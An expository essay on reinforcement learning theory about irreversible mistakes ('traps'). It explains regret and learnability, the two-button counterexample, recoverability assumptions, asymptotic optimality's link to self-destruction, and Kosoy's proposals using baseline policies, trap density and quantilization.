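# Assumptions that could make environments with irreversible catastrophes learnable

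## Why one irreversible mistake can defeat a learning guarantee

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act in an unknown environment by trying actions and seeing what follows. Much of its theory consists of performance guarantees, which are proofs that a learning method will, in the long run, do almost as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. These proofs nearly always require that the agent can recover from any mistake, but some real mistakes, such as a fatal car crash, are irreversible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory makes this assumption, explicitly or implicitly. Kosoy (2019) had similarly observed in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most known guarantees either let the agent start afresh at intervals or assume that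 the environment contains no traps.

Without the condition, there is no guarantee to prove unless another assumption replaces it, as an example with two buttons shows. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has made this gap one of the central problems of the learning-theoretic agenda, a programme that aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. The replacement might be an assumption that traps are rare, that simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones, or that dangers give some visible sign before they strike. Judging any of these assumptions requires precise definitions.

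### Environments, policies and regret

At each step, an agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. In an example from Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a robot's actions are its motor movements and the packets it sends over a network, and its observations are the data from its cameras and other sensors.

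A *policy*, written π, is a rule that tells the agent what to do after each possible history h. It gives a probability π(a | h) to each action a. An *environment*, written μ, is the rule for the other half of the exchange: it gives the probability μ(o, r | h, a) of each next observation o and reward r, given everything the agent has done and seen. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, work with definitions of this form, which leave room for worlds with hidden parts and long memories. Most of the field uses something narrower, the *Markov decision process* (MDP), an environment in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If s is the state that the history h ends in, then

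μ(s′, r | h, a) = μ(s′, r | s, a).

The agent should collect reward over a long time, and an endless sum of rewards may be infinite. A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, deals with this by scaling down each later step's reward. The value of a policy π in an environment μ is

V(π, μ) = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …],

where E is the average over everything that chance may do. The factor 1 − γ in front keeps values between 0 and 1, so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of exactly 1. How far ahead the agent looks depends on γ. At γ = 0.99 the first 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight, and at γ = 0.999 it takes 4,603 steps to reach the same share. Letting γ approach 1 therefore means judging the agent over a longer and longer future. This is the *long-horizon limit*.

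*Regret* compares the agent with a rival that knows the truth. It is the value of the best policy for the true environment, written V\*(μ), minus the value the agent obtains:

Reg(π, μ) = V\*(μ) − V(π, μ).

This regret is normalised to lie between 0 and 1, because values do. Many papers instead measure the total reward lost over m steps and require it to grow more slowly than m. This requirement is similar, since it means the average loss per step must approach zero as the horizon grows.

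The agent does not know which environment it is in. What it has is a *hypothesis class* H, the set of environments that it treats as possible. H is a *learnable class* if there is one learning method, which may use a different policy π_γ for each discount factor, such that

Reg(π_γ, μ) → 0 as γ → 1, for every μ in H.

The same method has to work whichever environment in H is the true one. Otherwise every class would meet the condition, since every environment has some policy that is best in it. For the same reason, a class with a single member is always learnable, however deadly that environment is. Learnability is a property of classes, and the actual world taken alone is trivially learnable.

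An agent may hold some members of H likelier than others. A *prior* gives each environment μ a probability w(μ) before any evidence arrives, and Bayes's rule then revises these probabilities as the history grows:

w(μ | h) = w(μ) · μ(h) / Σ w(ν) · ν(h),

where μ(h) is the probability that μ gives to what the agent has observed, given its actions, and the sum runs over all environments ν in the class. A *Bayes-optimal policy* maximises Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ), the value averaged over the prior. That is a promise about an average, whereas learnability is a promise about each environment separately. Statisticians call a promise of this second kind a frequentist guarantee.

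According to a proposition in Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, if any method learns a countable class of environments, then Bayes-optimal behaviour learns it too, provided the prior gives every environment in the class positive probability. A method whose regret vanishes in every environment also has vanishing average regret under the prior. The Bayes-optimal policy's average regret is no larger, so it vanishes too. Because regret is non-negative and the prior's weights are fixed and positive, the average can vanish only if the regret vanishes in every environment. So if Bayes-optimal behaviour with such a prior fails to learn a countable class, no other method can learn it.

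### Two buttons

Suppose a panel has two buttons, A and B, and the agent may press only once. In environment X, button A leads to a heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step forever, and button B leads to a hell, where the reward is 0 forever. Environment Y is the same with the buttons swapped. Each environment is an MDP with three states, counting the panel.

At the first step the history is empty, so a given policy must press A with the same probability p in both X and Y. Nothing the agent does afterwards changes any reward, so p alone determines its expected reward in each environment.

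| True environment | Best possible value | Value the agent obtains | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (A is good) | 1 | p | 1 − p |
| Y (B is good) | 1 | 1 − p | p |

The two regrets add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2. This bound does not depend on the discount factor γ, so a longer horizon does not lower it. The class {X, Y} is therefore not learnable. Choosing a button by a fair coin toss gives a regret of exactly 1/2 in each environment, and always pressing the same button gives 0 in one and 1 in the other.

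Unlimited memory and computing power would not change the result, because there is nothing to remember or compute when the agent chooses. A prior does not help either. An agent that gives X a probability of 0.6 will press A, which is Bayes-optimal and has an average value of 0.6, but the agent's regret is still 1 if the truth is Y.

Suppose the agent can also be cautious and leave the panel alone, earning a reward of s per step while it waits. Watching the panel reveals nothing about the buttons. An agent that waits forever has a regret of 1 − s in both environments. With s = 0.1, its regret is 0.9, much worse than tossing a coin. Waiting has low regret only when s is close to 1, in which case even the better button is only slightly better than waiting. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which the agent cannot neglect an untried action because it may lead to paradise,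 but cannot risk it because it may lead to disaster.

### When the agent can press again

The pair of environments becomes learnable if the agent may press a button at every step, receiving 1 whenever it presses the good button and 0 whenever it presses the bad one. The agent can press A first, stay with A if the reward is 1, and switch permanently to B if the reward is 0. If A is the good button, the regret is zero. If B is, the agent loses only the first reward, which has weight 1 − γ. That loss is 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999, and it goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

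The agent starts with the same knowledge it had in front of the first panel, and the only difference is how much it can lose by experimenting.

The second result still holds when rewards are noisy. If each button pays at random, like a slot machine, the agent must press many times to tell good buttons from bad. With k machines and m pulls, the best achievable worst-case total regret is of order √(km), so the loss per pull, of order √(k/m), still goes to zero. For MDPs, Leike quotes a bound by Auer and colleagues of order d·S·√(n·t), where S is the number of states, n the number of actions, t the number of steps, and d the "diameter", the average number of steps a policy needs to get from one state to any other. The bound is useful only if d is finite, which requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In the first panel, no route leads from hell to heaven, so d is infinite and the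 bound guarantees nothing.

A world without traps can still be slow to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an update of Kosoy's programme, describes a terminal that opens only to a password of n binary digits and allows any number of attempts. If all passwords are equally likely, the agent needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps to find the right one, or about a trillion for 40 digits. This is a serious difficulty for any practical theory. But for a fixed password length the search is finite, so a long enough horizon makes the time lost negligible, which no horizon can do for a permanent loss.

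The conclusion also depends on counting regret from the first step. Some of the literature uses a weaker standard, *asymptotic optimality*, which requires only that the agent's value from step t onwards approach the best value still available at step t. Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling meets a version of this standard in any countable class of environments that contains the true one, which includes the class {X, Y}. Thompson sampling draws an environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then draws again. With equal prior probabilities, it presses the wrong button half the time, and once in hell its behaviour is optimal because all actions there are equally worthless. Plaut and colleagues object that the standard permits catastrophic errors as long as the agent does as well as it can afterwards, which makes it of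 little use to someone who wants to avoid catastrophes.

### All computable environments

X and Y may look contrived, but adding other environments to the hypothesis class does not remove the problem they create. A learning guarantee must hold for every member of the class, so adding members cannot make it easier to satisfy, and the lower bound of 1/2 applies to any class that contains both X and Y. The class of all computable environments, those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, contains both, because each takes only a few lines of code. That class is therefore not learnable.

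That class matters partly because it very plausibly includes the world that real agents inhabit. Leike points out that quantum mechanics and general relativity, as physicists now formulate them, are computable, and that no evidence suggests an incomputable universe. The class is also close to the one over which AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, spreads its prior. Hutter gave the early statement of the problem in 2005. Leike credits the example to him and restates it in terms of total reward. Over m steps, a policy that commits to one action has a regret of 0 in one environment and m in the other, so its regret grows linearly with time in one of them. The restatements of 2023 and 2025 use essentially the same pair of environments.

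A second proposition in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a countable class of environments is learnable if every finite subset of it is learnable. Whenever a countable class is unlearnable, then, some finite set of its members is already unlearnable, which makes it less of a coincidence that two environments are enough. To restore the guarantee, an assumption must deal with every such set, either by excluding some of its members or by giving the agent evidence to tell them apart before it commits to an action. Exclusion is awkward in the two-button example. Excluding only X would be arbitrary, since A and B differ only in their labels. Excluding both environments would preserve the symmetry, but it would also rule out a kind of situation that does seem to occur.

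Giving up the guarantee and aiming for good average performance instead creates a computational problem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that once an MDP may contain irreversible transitions, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm does it in general. This holds even when the agent considers only a small number of hypotheses, all of them deterministic.

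### What counts as a trap

Write V\*(h) for the best value still available after history h, counted from that moment on, and V\*(h, a) for the best value still available if the agent's next action is a. The difference

L(h, a) = V\*(h) − V\*(h, a)

is what the action costs. A *trap* is an action that loses long-term value, which is to say that L(h, a) does not go to 0 as γ approaches 1. No later behaviour can win this value back, because V\*(h, a) already supposes the best possible later behaviour. In environment X, pressing B costs 1 at every discount factor, so it is a trap. On the panel that lets the agent press again, the wrong button costs 1 − γ, and it is not.

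This is roughly Kosoy's definition, and it differs from the everyday idea of a trap as a place one cannot leave. In environment X, heaven is as inescapable as hell, yet pressing A is not a trap. By the second law of thermodynamics, almost every physical process is irreversible in some respect, so if irreversibility were the test, nearly everything an agent does would count as a trap. The definition also uses expected value. Suppose one action secures a reward of 1 forever, and a second does the same except for a 1 per cent chance of 0 forever. The second action lowers expected value by 0.01 at every γ, so it is a trap, even though 99 out of 100 agents that took it would never notice a loss. If every available action carried the same 1 per cent risk, none of them would be a trap.

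An unavoidable end state is the extreme case of this. Physicists expect that the universe may one day reach heat death, when no usable energy remains. If every policy ends there, including the best one, then an action is not a trap just because it leads there. There is always at least one action that is not a trap, namely the best one.

The heat death also exposes a weakness in the definition. If a world ends after 1,000 steps whatever the agent does, with zero reward from then on, an action that forfeits all the reward before the end would ordinarily count as a disaster. The loss is at most 1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰, which at γ = 0.99 is nearly all the value. But as γ approaches 1, the loss goes to zero, because the first 1,000 steps make up a vanishing share of the total discount weight. Under the strict definition, a world that is certain to end therefore contains no traps.

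For such worlds one has to fix γ at some value below 1, and an action is then a trap to the degree that it loses a substantial fraction of the available value. For example, a bad button might give zero reward for k steps and then return the agent to the panel, where it can choose the good button and receive a reward of 1 per step forever. Pressing the bad button loses a fraction 1 − γᵏ of the available value.

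| Length of the hell | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 100 steps | 0.634 | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 steps | over 0.999 | 0.632 | 0.095 |
| Permanent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row is a trap in the long-horizon limit. But for an agent with γ = 0.99, a thousand steps of hell are almost as bad as an eternity, and someone has to choose where to draw the line between setbacks and traps in that column.

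Whether an action is a trap depends on how the hypothesis class divides the agent's uncertainty between ignorance about which environment is real and chance within an environment. Suppose that a fair coin inside the environment decides, after the agent has pressed a button, which button was the good one. There is now only one possible environment, and both buttons have a value of 1/2 in it. The best policy also gets 1/2, so the agent's regret is 0 and neither button is a trap. Yet half of all agents still end up in hell, just as they did when X and Y were separate hypotheses and the agent tossed the coin itself. Relabeling ignorance as chance can therefore remove traps from the formal description without reducing the number of agents that end up in hell.

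### The question Kosoy drew from this

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives some reasons to hesitate before responding to this problem by judging an agent only on its average performance over a prior, which is a weaker standard. An average over many possible universes does not explain why an agent should do well in the one that exists. Learning a fact can naturally be read as coming to behave as well as the fact allows, which is already a guarantee about the case where the fact is true. And evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, but they turned out to be able to write code and design rockets. This breadth hints that intelligence works across environments for some general reason, rather than because one prior happens to match one world.

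But no agent can work well in every computable environment, so the general reason must lie partly in the environments. In 2018 Kosoy therefore turned from the algorithm to the environment, and asked what a theory must assume about it to define intelligence by its effectiveness.

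## What an assumption about traps must achieve

The usual way to handle irreversible mistakes is to assume *recoverability*, which means that an agent can regain nearly all long-term value after any mistake. This assumption has several forms, which differ mainly in how the agent recovers.

### Recoverability and what it buys

With periodic resets, something outside the agent returns it to its starting point every n steps. At the two-button panel, an agent that presses the wrong button spends the rest of that period in hell, then presses the other button after the reset and loses nothing more. It loses at most n rewards in total, so its average loss over m steps is at most n/m, which goes to zero as m grows. The assumption suits board games and simulators. The guarantee holds however deadly the environment is between resets, because each reset undoes the damage.

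A *communicating* MDP has no outside rescuer. Instead, some policy must lead from any state to any other, so the diameter d is finite. An agent that has taken a bad action can then travel back to the state where it took it, in at most d steps on average, and follow the best policy from there. The loss L(h, a) from any action therefore satisfies

L(h, a) ≤ 1 − γᵈ⁺¹.

With d = 50, the bound is 0.40 at γ = 0.99, 0.05 at 0.999 and 0.005 at 0.9999. It goes to zero as γ approaches 1 for any finite d, so no action in a communicating MDP is a trap. Kosoy proved a regret bound without resets in *Entropic regret I deterministic MDPs*, and acknowledged that it required a "no traps" assumption.

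Returning to an earlier state makes little sense in environments with hidden parts and long memories, where no history ever repeats. Leike and colleagues therefore compare values instead of states. Their condition on an environment μ is that

sup over π of | E under π\* of V\*(hₜ) − E under π of V\*(hₜ) | → 0 as t → ∞,

where hₜ is the history before step t, π\* is the best policy for μ, and "sup over π" picks the policy that makes the difference largest. The first term is the value still available to an agent that has behaved perfectly so far. The second is the value still available to one that has behaved as badly as possible and now switches to the best policy. In the two-button world the difference is 1 at every t after the first press.

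This condition is stricter than it looks when γ is fixed. At γ = 0.99, a mistake that wipes out ten steps of reward loses about 9.6 per cent of the value, whether the agent makes it at step 10 or at step 10 million. Leike and colleagues suggest a discount weight of e^(−√t)/√t for step t, which makes the agent look further ahead as time passes. The next 940 steps or so carry 99 per cent of the remaining weight at step 10,000, and the next 9,200 or so do at step one million, so losing ten steps matters less and less. They prove that, with discounting of this kind, Thompson sampling's total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps whenever the true environment is recoverable, even if other environments in the class contain traps. The proof gives no rate, so it puts no limit on how long the agent may need.

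None of these conditions helps an agent deal with traps, because each one assumes that there are none. An algorithm designed for a world where all mistakes are reversible can fail completely where some are not, because it disregards irreversible mistakes. Other unrealistic assumptions can do little harm. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that algorithms designed for Gaussian noise often do only slightly worse when real noise has another shape.

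One could try to make the assumption true by training agents only in laboratories, where they can do no lasting harm. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet real-world situations that the laboratory did not contain, and that models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.

### The cost of asymptotic optimality

Another response is to keep the irreversible environments and lower the standard to asymptotic optimality, which an agent can meet even after it has caused a catastrophe. Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). The strong version requires the gap between the agent's value and the best value still available to go to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires only the gap's average over time to go to zero with probability 1, so the agent may keep making bad mistakes forever as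 long as the fraction of time it spends on them goes to zero.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs an agent called Inq that achieves even the strong version in every computable environment, provided the agent's horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects exploration to reduce its uncertainty. Its per-environment guarantee needs no assumption about traps.

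A year later the same three researchers proved that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem has one condition on the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that the value the agent can expect never approaches 1, the maximum.

The proof begins by showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose a robot has put its hand in a fire three times and never does so again. A second environment is identical to the true one, except that putting its hand in the fire a fourth time gives the robot the maximum reward forever after. This environment is computable, so the robot must be asymptotically optimal in it too. While it avoids the fire, the robot receives the same observations and behaves the same way in both environments. But in the second one, the robot could achieve a value of 1 whenever there is a fire, and by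 No Heaven it is getting less than that. The gap never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. So the robot must try the fire a fourth time, and the same argument applies to the fifth. It also applies to every computable course of action of any fixed length, in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

Suppose situations keep recurring in which some short course of action would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. The agent takes that course infinitely often, and its chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε = 0.01, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000. The agent is certain to be destroyed unless these situations eventually stop arising. If they stop, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because a person or an autopilot would have to lose a great deal of normal ability before self-destruction became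 impossible. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents if the dangerous situations take up a positive share of their time.

One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. Leike and colleagues had already observed that such an agent must explore every trap in case it hides treasure. *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper about a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, concluded that asymptotic optimality is not a particularly good measure in general environments and called finding a better one an open problem.

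Bayes-optimal agents can avoid this fate because they can decide that further exploration is not worth it. Cohen and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a prior probability of 1/2 that it never pays. At the start, trying action 1 once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If action 1 still pays nothing at step 100, the probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. One more attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent does better to stop. If action 1 would have started paying at step 200, the agent will earn half of what it could have earned from that step on. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal, even though its choices were optimal given its beliefs.

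The theorem depends on the size of the hypothesis class. The robot has to return to the fire only because the class includes environments in which the next attempt opens the gates of heaven. If an assumption excluded those environments, the robot could learn that fire is bad and stop returning to it. So the result is more an argument for restricting the environments that per-environment guarantees cover than an argument against such guarantees.

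### Four tests

A replacement for recoverability has to answer four questions.

1. Sufficiency: does the assumption make regret vanish in every environment that satisfies it?
2. Content: does it say more than "the class is learnable"?
3. Checkability: can someone tell whether a given class or prior satisfies it?
4. Plausibility: is it likely to be true of the world in which the agent will act?

Recoverability does well on every question except the last. It leads to vanishing regret in MDPs with finitely many states, and its definition doesn't mention a learner. Given a full table of an MDP's transitions, a simple graph search shows whether every state is reachable from every other. An agent in an unknown world has no such table, and it cannot test whether an action is reversible without risking a change it can't undo. But the main problem is that the assumption is false in any environment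 where an irreversible accident, such as a car crash, can happen.

A class can also be unlearnable even if none of its environments contains a trap, so ruling out traps, as recoverability does, is not always sufficient. Suppose that each environment has an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and the agent earns 1 at each step if it guesses the next digit and 0 otherwise. A wrong guess loses that step's reward but has no later effect. If the class contains every possible sequence, the agent cannot learn anything about the next digit from past ones. Averaged over all sequences, any method has a regret of 1/2 at every discount factor, so its regret cannot go to zero in all of them.

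Learning can also fail when agents cannot see their rewards. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents that can estimate their reward only through an experiment, which may itself sacrifice reward. Such a problem can be unlearnable even when nothing irreversible happens. If two actions look exactly alike and no experiment can tell them apart without sacrificing too much reward, the agent can choose again at every step and still never learn which is better.

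### Assumptions that only restate learnability

The content test is the hardest of the four to pass. An agent's designer could assume that the hypothesis class contains only the actual world. This assumption is sufficient, because a class with one member is always learnable, and it is true if the designer has named the right world. But it is useless, because it leaves the agent nothing to learn.

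A more tempting assumption is that some base policy avoids traps in every environment of the class. It sounds like a substantive claim about the world, but every learnable class satisfies it. An agent's regret is the discounted sum of what its own actions cost:

Reg(π, μ) = E[L(h₀, a₀) + γ·L(h₁, a₁) + γ²·L(h₂, a₂) + …].

If a method learns a class, this sum goes to zero in every environment in the class. The method must therefore avoid traps, at least while its actions still have any weight after discounting. So for any learnable class, the learning method itself can serve as the base policy, and the assumption holds automatically.

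The existence of a trap-avoiding base policy is necessary for learnability but, without further conditions, not sufficient. Suppose the agent can also wait at the two-button panel and receive a small reward at each step. When γ is close to 1, waiting one more step loses almost no value, because the agent can still press the good button afterwards. Waiting is therefore never a trap, and the policy of waiting forever avoids traps in both environments, but the pair of environments is still unlearnable.

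Kosoy noticed the circularity and suggested limiting the base policy, for instance by restricting how much computation it may use. A policy simple enough to specify in advance cannot be the learner itself, so the assumption becomes a claim that could turn out to be false.

The same difficulty affects the idea that the world contains catastrophic dangers, but agents know enough to avoid them by the time they face them. This idea concerns the whole prior, because what an agent knows at a given moment depends on which other environments it considered possible. Kosoy doubted that it adds anything to the assumption that the prior is learnable. To give it content, one would have to specify what the early evidence is and why it reveals the later danger.

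### Splitting one prior in different ways

The content test has a further complication, because a class can become learnable through a change of bookkeeping. The coin inside the two-button world did this by merging X and Y into one environment, and the same trick works for any prior. If an agent gives each environment μ a probability w(μ), it can treat the mixture

ξ = Σ w(μ) · μ

as one environment in which chance makes the draw. The Bayes-optimal policy and its average value stay exactly the same, but the hypothesis class now has a single member. An assumption that traps are absent, or rare, is therefore incomplete until it says which uncertainty counts as the agent's ignorance and which as chance in the world.

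Kosoy has proposed making use of this freedom. She measures regret on average over the prior:

Rg(γ) = Σ w(μ)·V\*(μ) − V\*(ξ).

The first term is the average value for an agent that is told which hypothesis is true, and the second is the value of the best policy for an agent that is not told. The second term depends only on the mixture ξ, but the first depends on how one splits ξ into hypotheses, so the same mixture may be unlearnable under one split and learnable under another.

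Suppose an agent must first press one of two buttons and can never change its choice. The good button adds 1/2 to its reward at every later step. At each of those steps, the agent also pulls one of two levers. One lever always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives nothing. All four combinations of good button and good lever are equally likely. The agent can find the good lever by trying both, but it has to guess the button, so its average value over the four combinations approaches 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 as the horizon grows.

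| What the hypotheses specify | Number of hypotheses | Average value if told the hypothesis | Average value if not told | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button and lever | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Button only | 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Lever only | 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

The rows describe the same agent in the same circumstances. In the "lever only" split, which button is good is random within each hypothesis, leaving only a learnable question about levers. The split with one hypothesis is also learnable, but it leaves nothing to learn. Kosoy expects a given mixture to typically have many learnable splits, each representing some part of the information that an agent can safely acquire.

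Kosoy offers this as a way to define *sample complexity*, the amount of experience an agent needs to learn something. It seems well suited to that purpose, because one can ask how fast regret falls in the "lever only" row without having to answer the hopeless question about buttons. It does not help agents that press the wrong button, which still lose half of their reward forever. It also does not explain why an intelligent agent should succeed in the actual world, a question she treats separately.

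### How hard it is to check

Two claims about computation, with unequal support, bear on the checkability test. The first is that Bayes-optimal planning with traps is NP-hard, which Kosoy initially posed as an open question in *Computational complexity of RL with traps*. The hardness results she knew of covered environments with random transitions and ruled out only an efficient algorithm for the exact optimum, so an efficient algorithm for a good approximation remained possible. She later added a note that an answer on a question-and-answer site for theoretical computer scientists had "more or less" resolved the question. The answer confirmed the hardness and gave the unavoidable error as at least some constant divided by the number of hypotheses.

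A related result appears in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a survey of planning when the model of the environment is uncertain. It reports that maximising a weighted sum of values over several MDPs with different transition probabilities is NP-hard. If the weights are prior probabilities, this sum is the Bayesian average. But the result concerns exact solutions, so it does not show how close an efficient algorithm can come to the maximum, which is what Kosoy asked.

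In environments without traps, posterior sampling, a form of Thompson sampling, approaches Bayes-optimal performance in the long-horizon limit. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem if the prior is an explicit list of MDPs. Kosoy notes that when there are traps, the same algorithm is more or less guaranteed to enter any of them given enough time.

She also claims, in an informal note without a proof, that even deciding whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard. *Proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* also proves that Bayes-optimal policies learn any countable class that is learnable at all, so the obvious check is to compute those policies and see whether their regret vanishes. Computing them is NP-hard, which is some reason to expect the decision to be hard too, but a quicker check might not need them.

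The nearest published result concerns *multi-environment MDPs*, which are finite sets of MDPs with the same states and actions. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a single strategy can achieve a goal with probability 1 in every MDP in the set. For several kinds of goal, this problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP.

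The question resembles learnability, since one strategy has to succeed whichever environment is real. But learnability requires only that regret approach zero, not reach it. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives cases in which strategies can bring the probability of success arbitrarily close to 1 in two environments at once, although no strategy reaches 1 in both. Hardness of one question therefore does not automatically imply hardness of the other, and Kosoy's second claim remains plausible but unproved.

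Both claims concern the worst case over arbitrary lists of hypotheses. Brunskill found in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* that the Bayes-optimal policy can be computed efficiently for many problems with a finite set of possible worlds. Because the general problem is hard, Kosoy concluded that research should look for particular types of learnable priors that an efficient algorithm can recognise.

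## Assuming that traps are rare

A prior under which traps exist but are rare might be learnable. People take thousands of actions a day without causing irreversible harm, and an agent that could expect the same might accept a small risk in order to learn. But "rare" can mean that few of the available actions are traps, that some ordinary way of behaving seldom leads into one, or that only strongly optimised behaviour leads into one.

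### Counting actions and counting behaviour

Suppose the panel has a million buttons. One leads to heaven, one leads to hell, and each of the others gives a small reward s and lets the agent press again. Any arrangement of the buttons is possible. Only one action in a million is a trap, but the heaven and hell buttons look the same until the agent presses them. Averaged over all arrangements, the agent is as likely to reach hell first as heaven, whatever order it tries the buttons in, so no method can achieve an average value above 1/2 or s, whichever is larger. The best possible value is 1, so with s = 0.1, every method has a regret of at least 1/2 in some arrangement. This bound does not depend on the number of buttons, so an agent that has to search is no safer with a million buttons than with two.

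How rare traps are also depends on how one divides behaviour into actions. Splitting one harmless button into a thousand harmless buttons lowers the fraction of actions that are traps but doesn't otherwise change the environment.

It makes more sense to ask how often an agent would enter a trap. This requires a *baseline policy* σ, a default way of behaving assumed to be low-risk. The *trap density* ε is the probability per step that the baseline policy enters a trap. A deadly button adds to ε only as much as the baseline is likely to press it, and splitting the harmless buttons doesn't change ε.

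The idea that only strongly optimised behaviour reaches traps also depends on trap density. Kosoy has described a world that is effectively reversible as long as nobody applies too much "optimization power" to it. She suggested measuring that power by how far a policy departs from a baseline, perhaps together with how much computation the policy needs. On this measure, traps are hard to reach by accident if the baseline has a low trap density and policies close to it keep most of its safety. Whether they do is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on how closeness to the baseline is defined.

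### A baseline and a limit on departures

Kosoy's 2018 proposal began with the guess that humanity has not yet fallen into a trap because it happens to live in a fairly favourable environment. A single person or small group would struggle to ruin things for everyone, and large numbers of people rarely coordinate to explore an unusual policy at the same time. Human history would then roughly resemble learning with resets, with each life as one episode.

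To formalise this, she proposed taking a baseline policy from prior knowledge and assuming that it falls into traps at some rate. The lower that rate, the further the agent may depart from the baseline. She expected a regret bound to follow, but the proposal did not include one.

The limit on departures comes from *quantilization*, a method that Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for agents whose stated goal leaves out something their operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A q-quantilizer ranks its possible actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones whose total probability under the baseline is q, and picks one of them at random, with chances proportional to their baseline probabilities.

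Suppose the baseline is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 actions, and the one that looks best is a trap. The baseline has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking it. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses from the 100 best-looking actions, so its chance is 1 per cent. A 0.01-quantilizer chooses from the best-looking 10, so its chance is 10 per cent. An agent that maximises expected utility always takes the trap.

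In general, a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline, so the expected value of any non-negative cost grows by at most the same factor. According to MIRI, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the baseline's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. No other strategy with the same cost limit has a higher expected utility. If the cost could fall on any action, a strategy can guarantee the limit only by keeping each action's probability within 1/q times its baseline probability. Expected utility is then highest when the top-ranked actions get as much probability as this cap allows.

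This reasoning relies on the baseline to avoid dangers that the agent's designer has not listed. *When to use quantilization* defends this by arguing that a teacher writing down a reward may forget some possible failures, but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. The guarantee is the best available when anything the teacher leaves out can only make an action worse, as is the case with traps.

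### Ways to measure the departure

The largest ratio between two sets of probabilities P and Q has a standard name. Its logarithm is the *Rényi divergence of order infinity*,

D∞(P‖Q) = ln max over x of P(x)/Q(x).

A q-quantilizer is therefore an agent whose divergence from the baseline, in this sense, is at most ln(1/q). Kosoy proposed using "some variant" of Rényi divergence without fixing the order. The order matters because divergences of lower order limit an average of the ratios instead of the largest one, so a few outcomes, possibly including the trap, can become far more likely as long as the rest do not.

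Suppose the baseline has a total trap risk of 0.1 per cent, and the agent's divergence from it is at most ln 20, about 3.0.

| Order of the divergence | What the limit applies to | Highest possible trap risk |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity | Logarithm of the largest ratio | 2% |
| 2 | Logarithm of the agent's average ratio | about 14% |
| 1 (Kullback–Leibler) | The agent's average log-ratio | about 53% |

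With order infinity, the agent's risk is always proportional to the baseline's, but with order 2 it can grow with the square root of the baseline's risk. Making the baseline 100 times safer may then make the agent only 10 times safer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the most common in machine learning, gives the least protection against rare disasters.

### From one decision to a long life

If the baseline's trap density is ε at every step, its probability of surviving T steps is

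(1 − ε)ᵀ.

If an agent's chance ε of entering a trap is one in a million at each step, its chance of having avoided every trap is about 90 per cent after 100,000 steps, 37 per cent after a million, and under 0.01 per cent after 10 million.

For an agent that departs from the baseline, the safest limit applies to its whole life. Let h be a complete history of T steps, and suppose that no such history is more than k times as likely under the agent's policy π as under σ. Adding up the probabilities of all histories that contain a trap gives

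P(trap under π) ≤ k · P(trap under σ).

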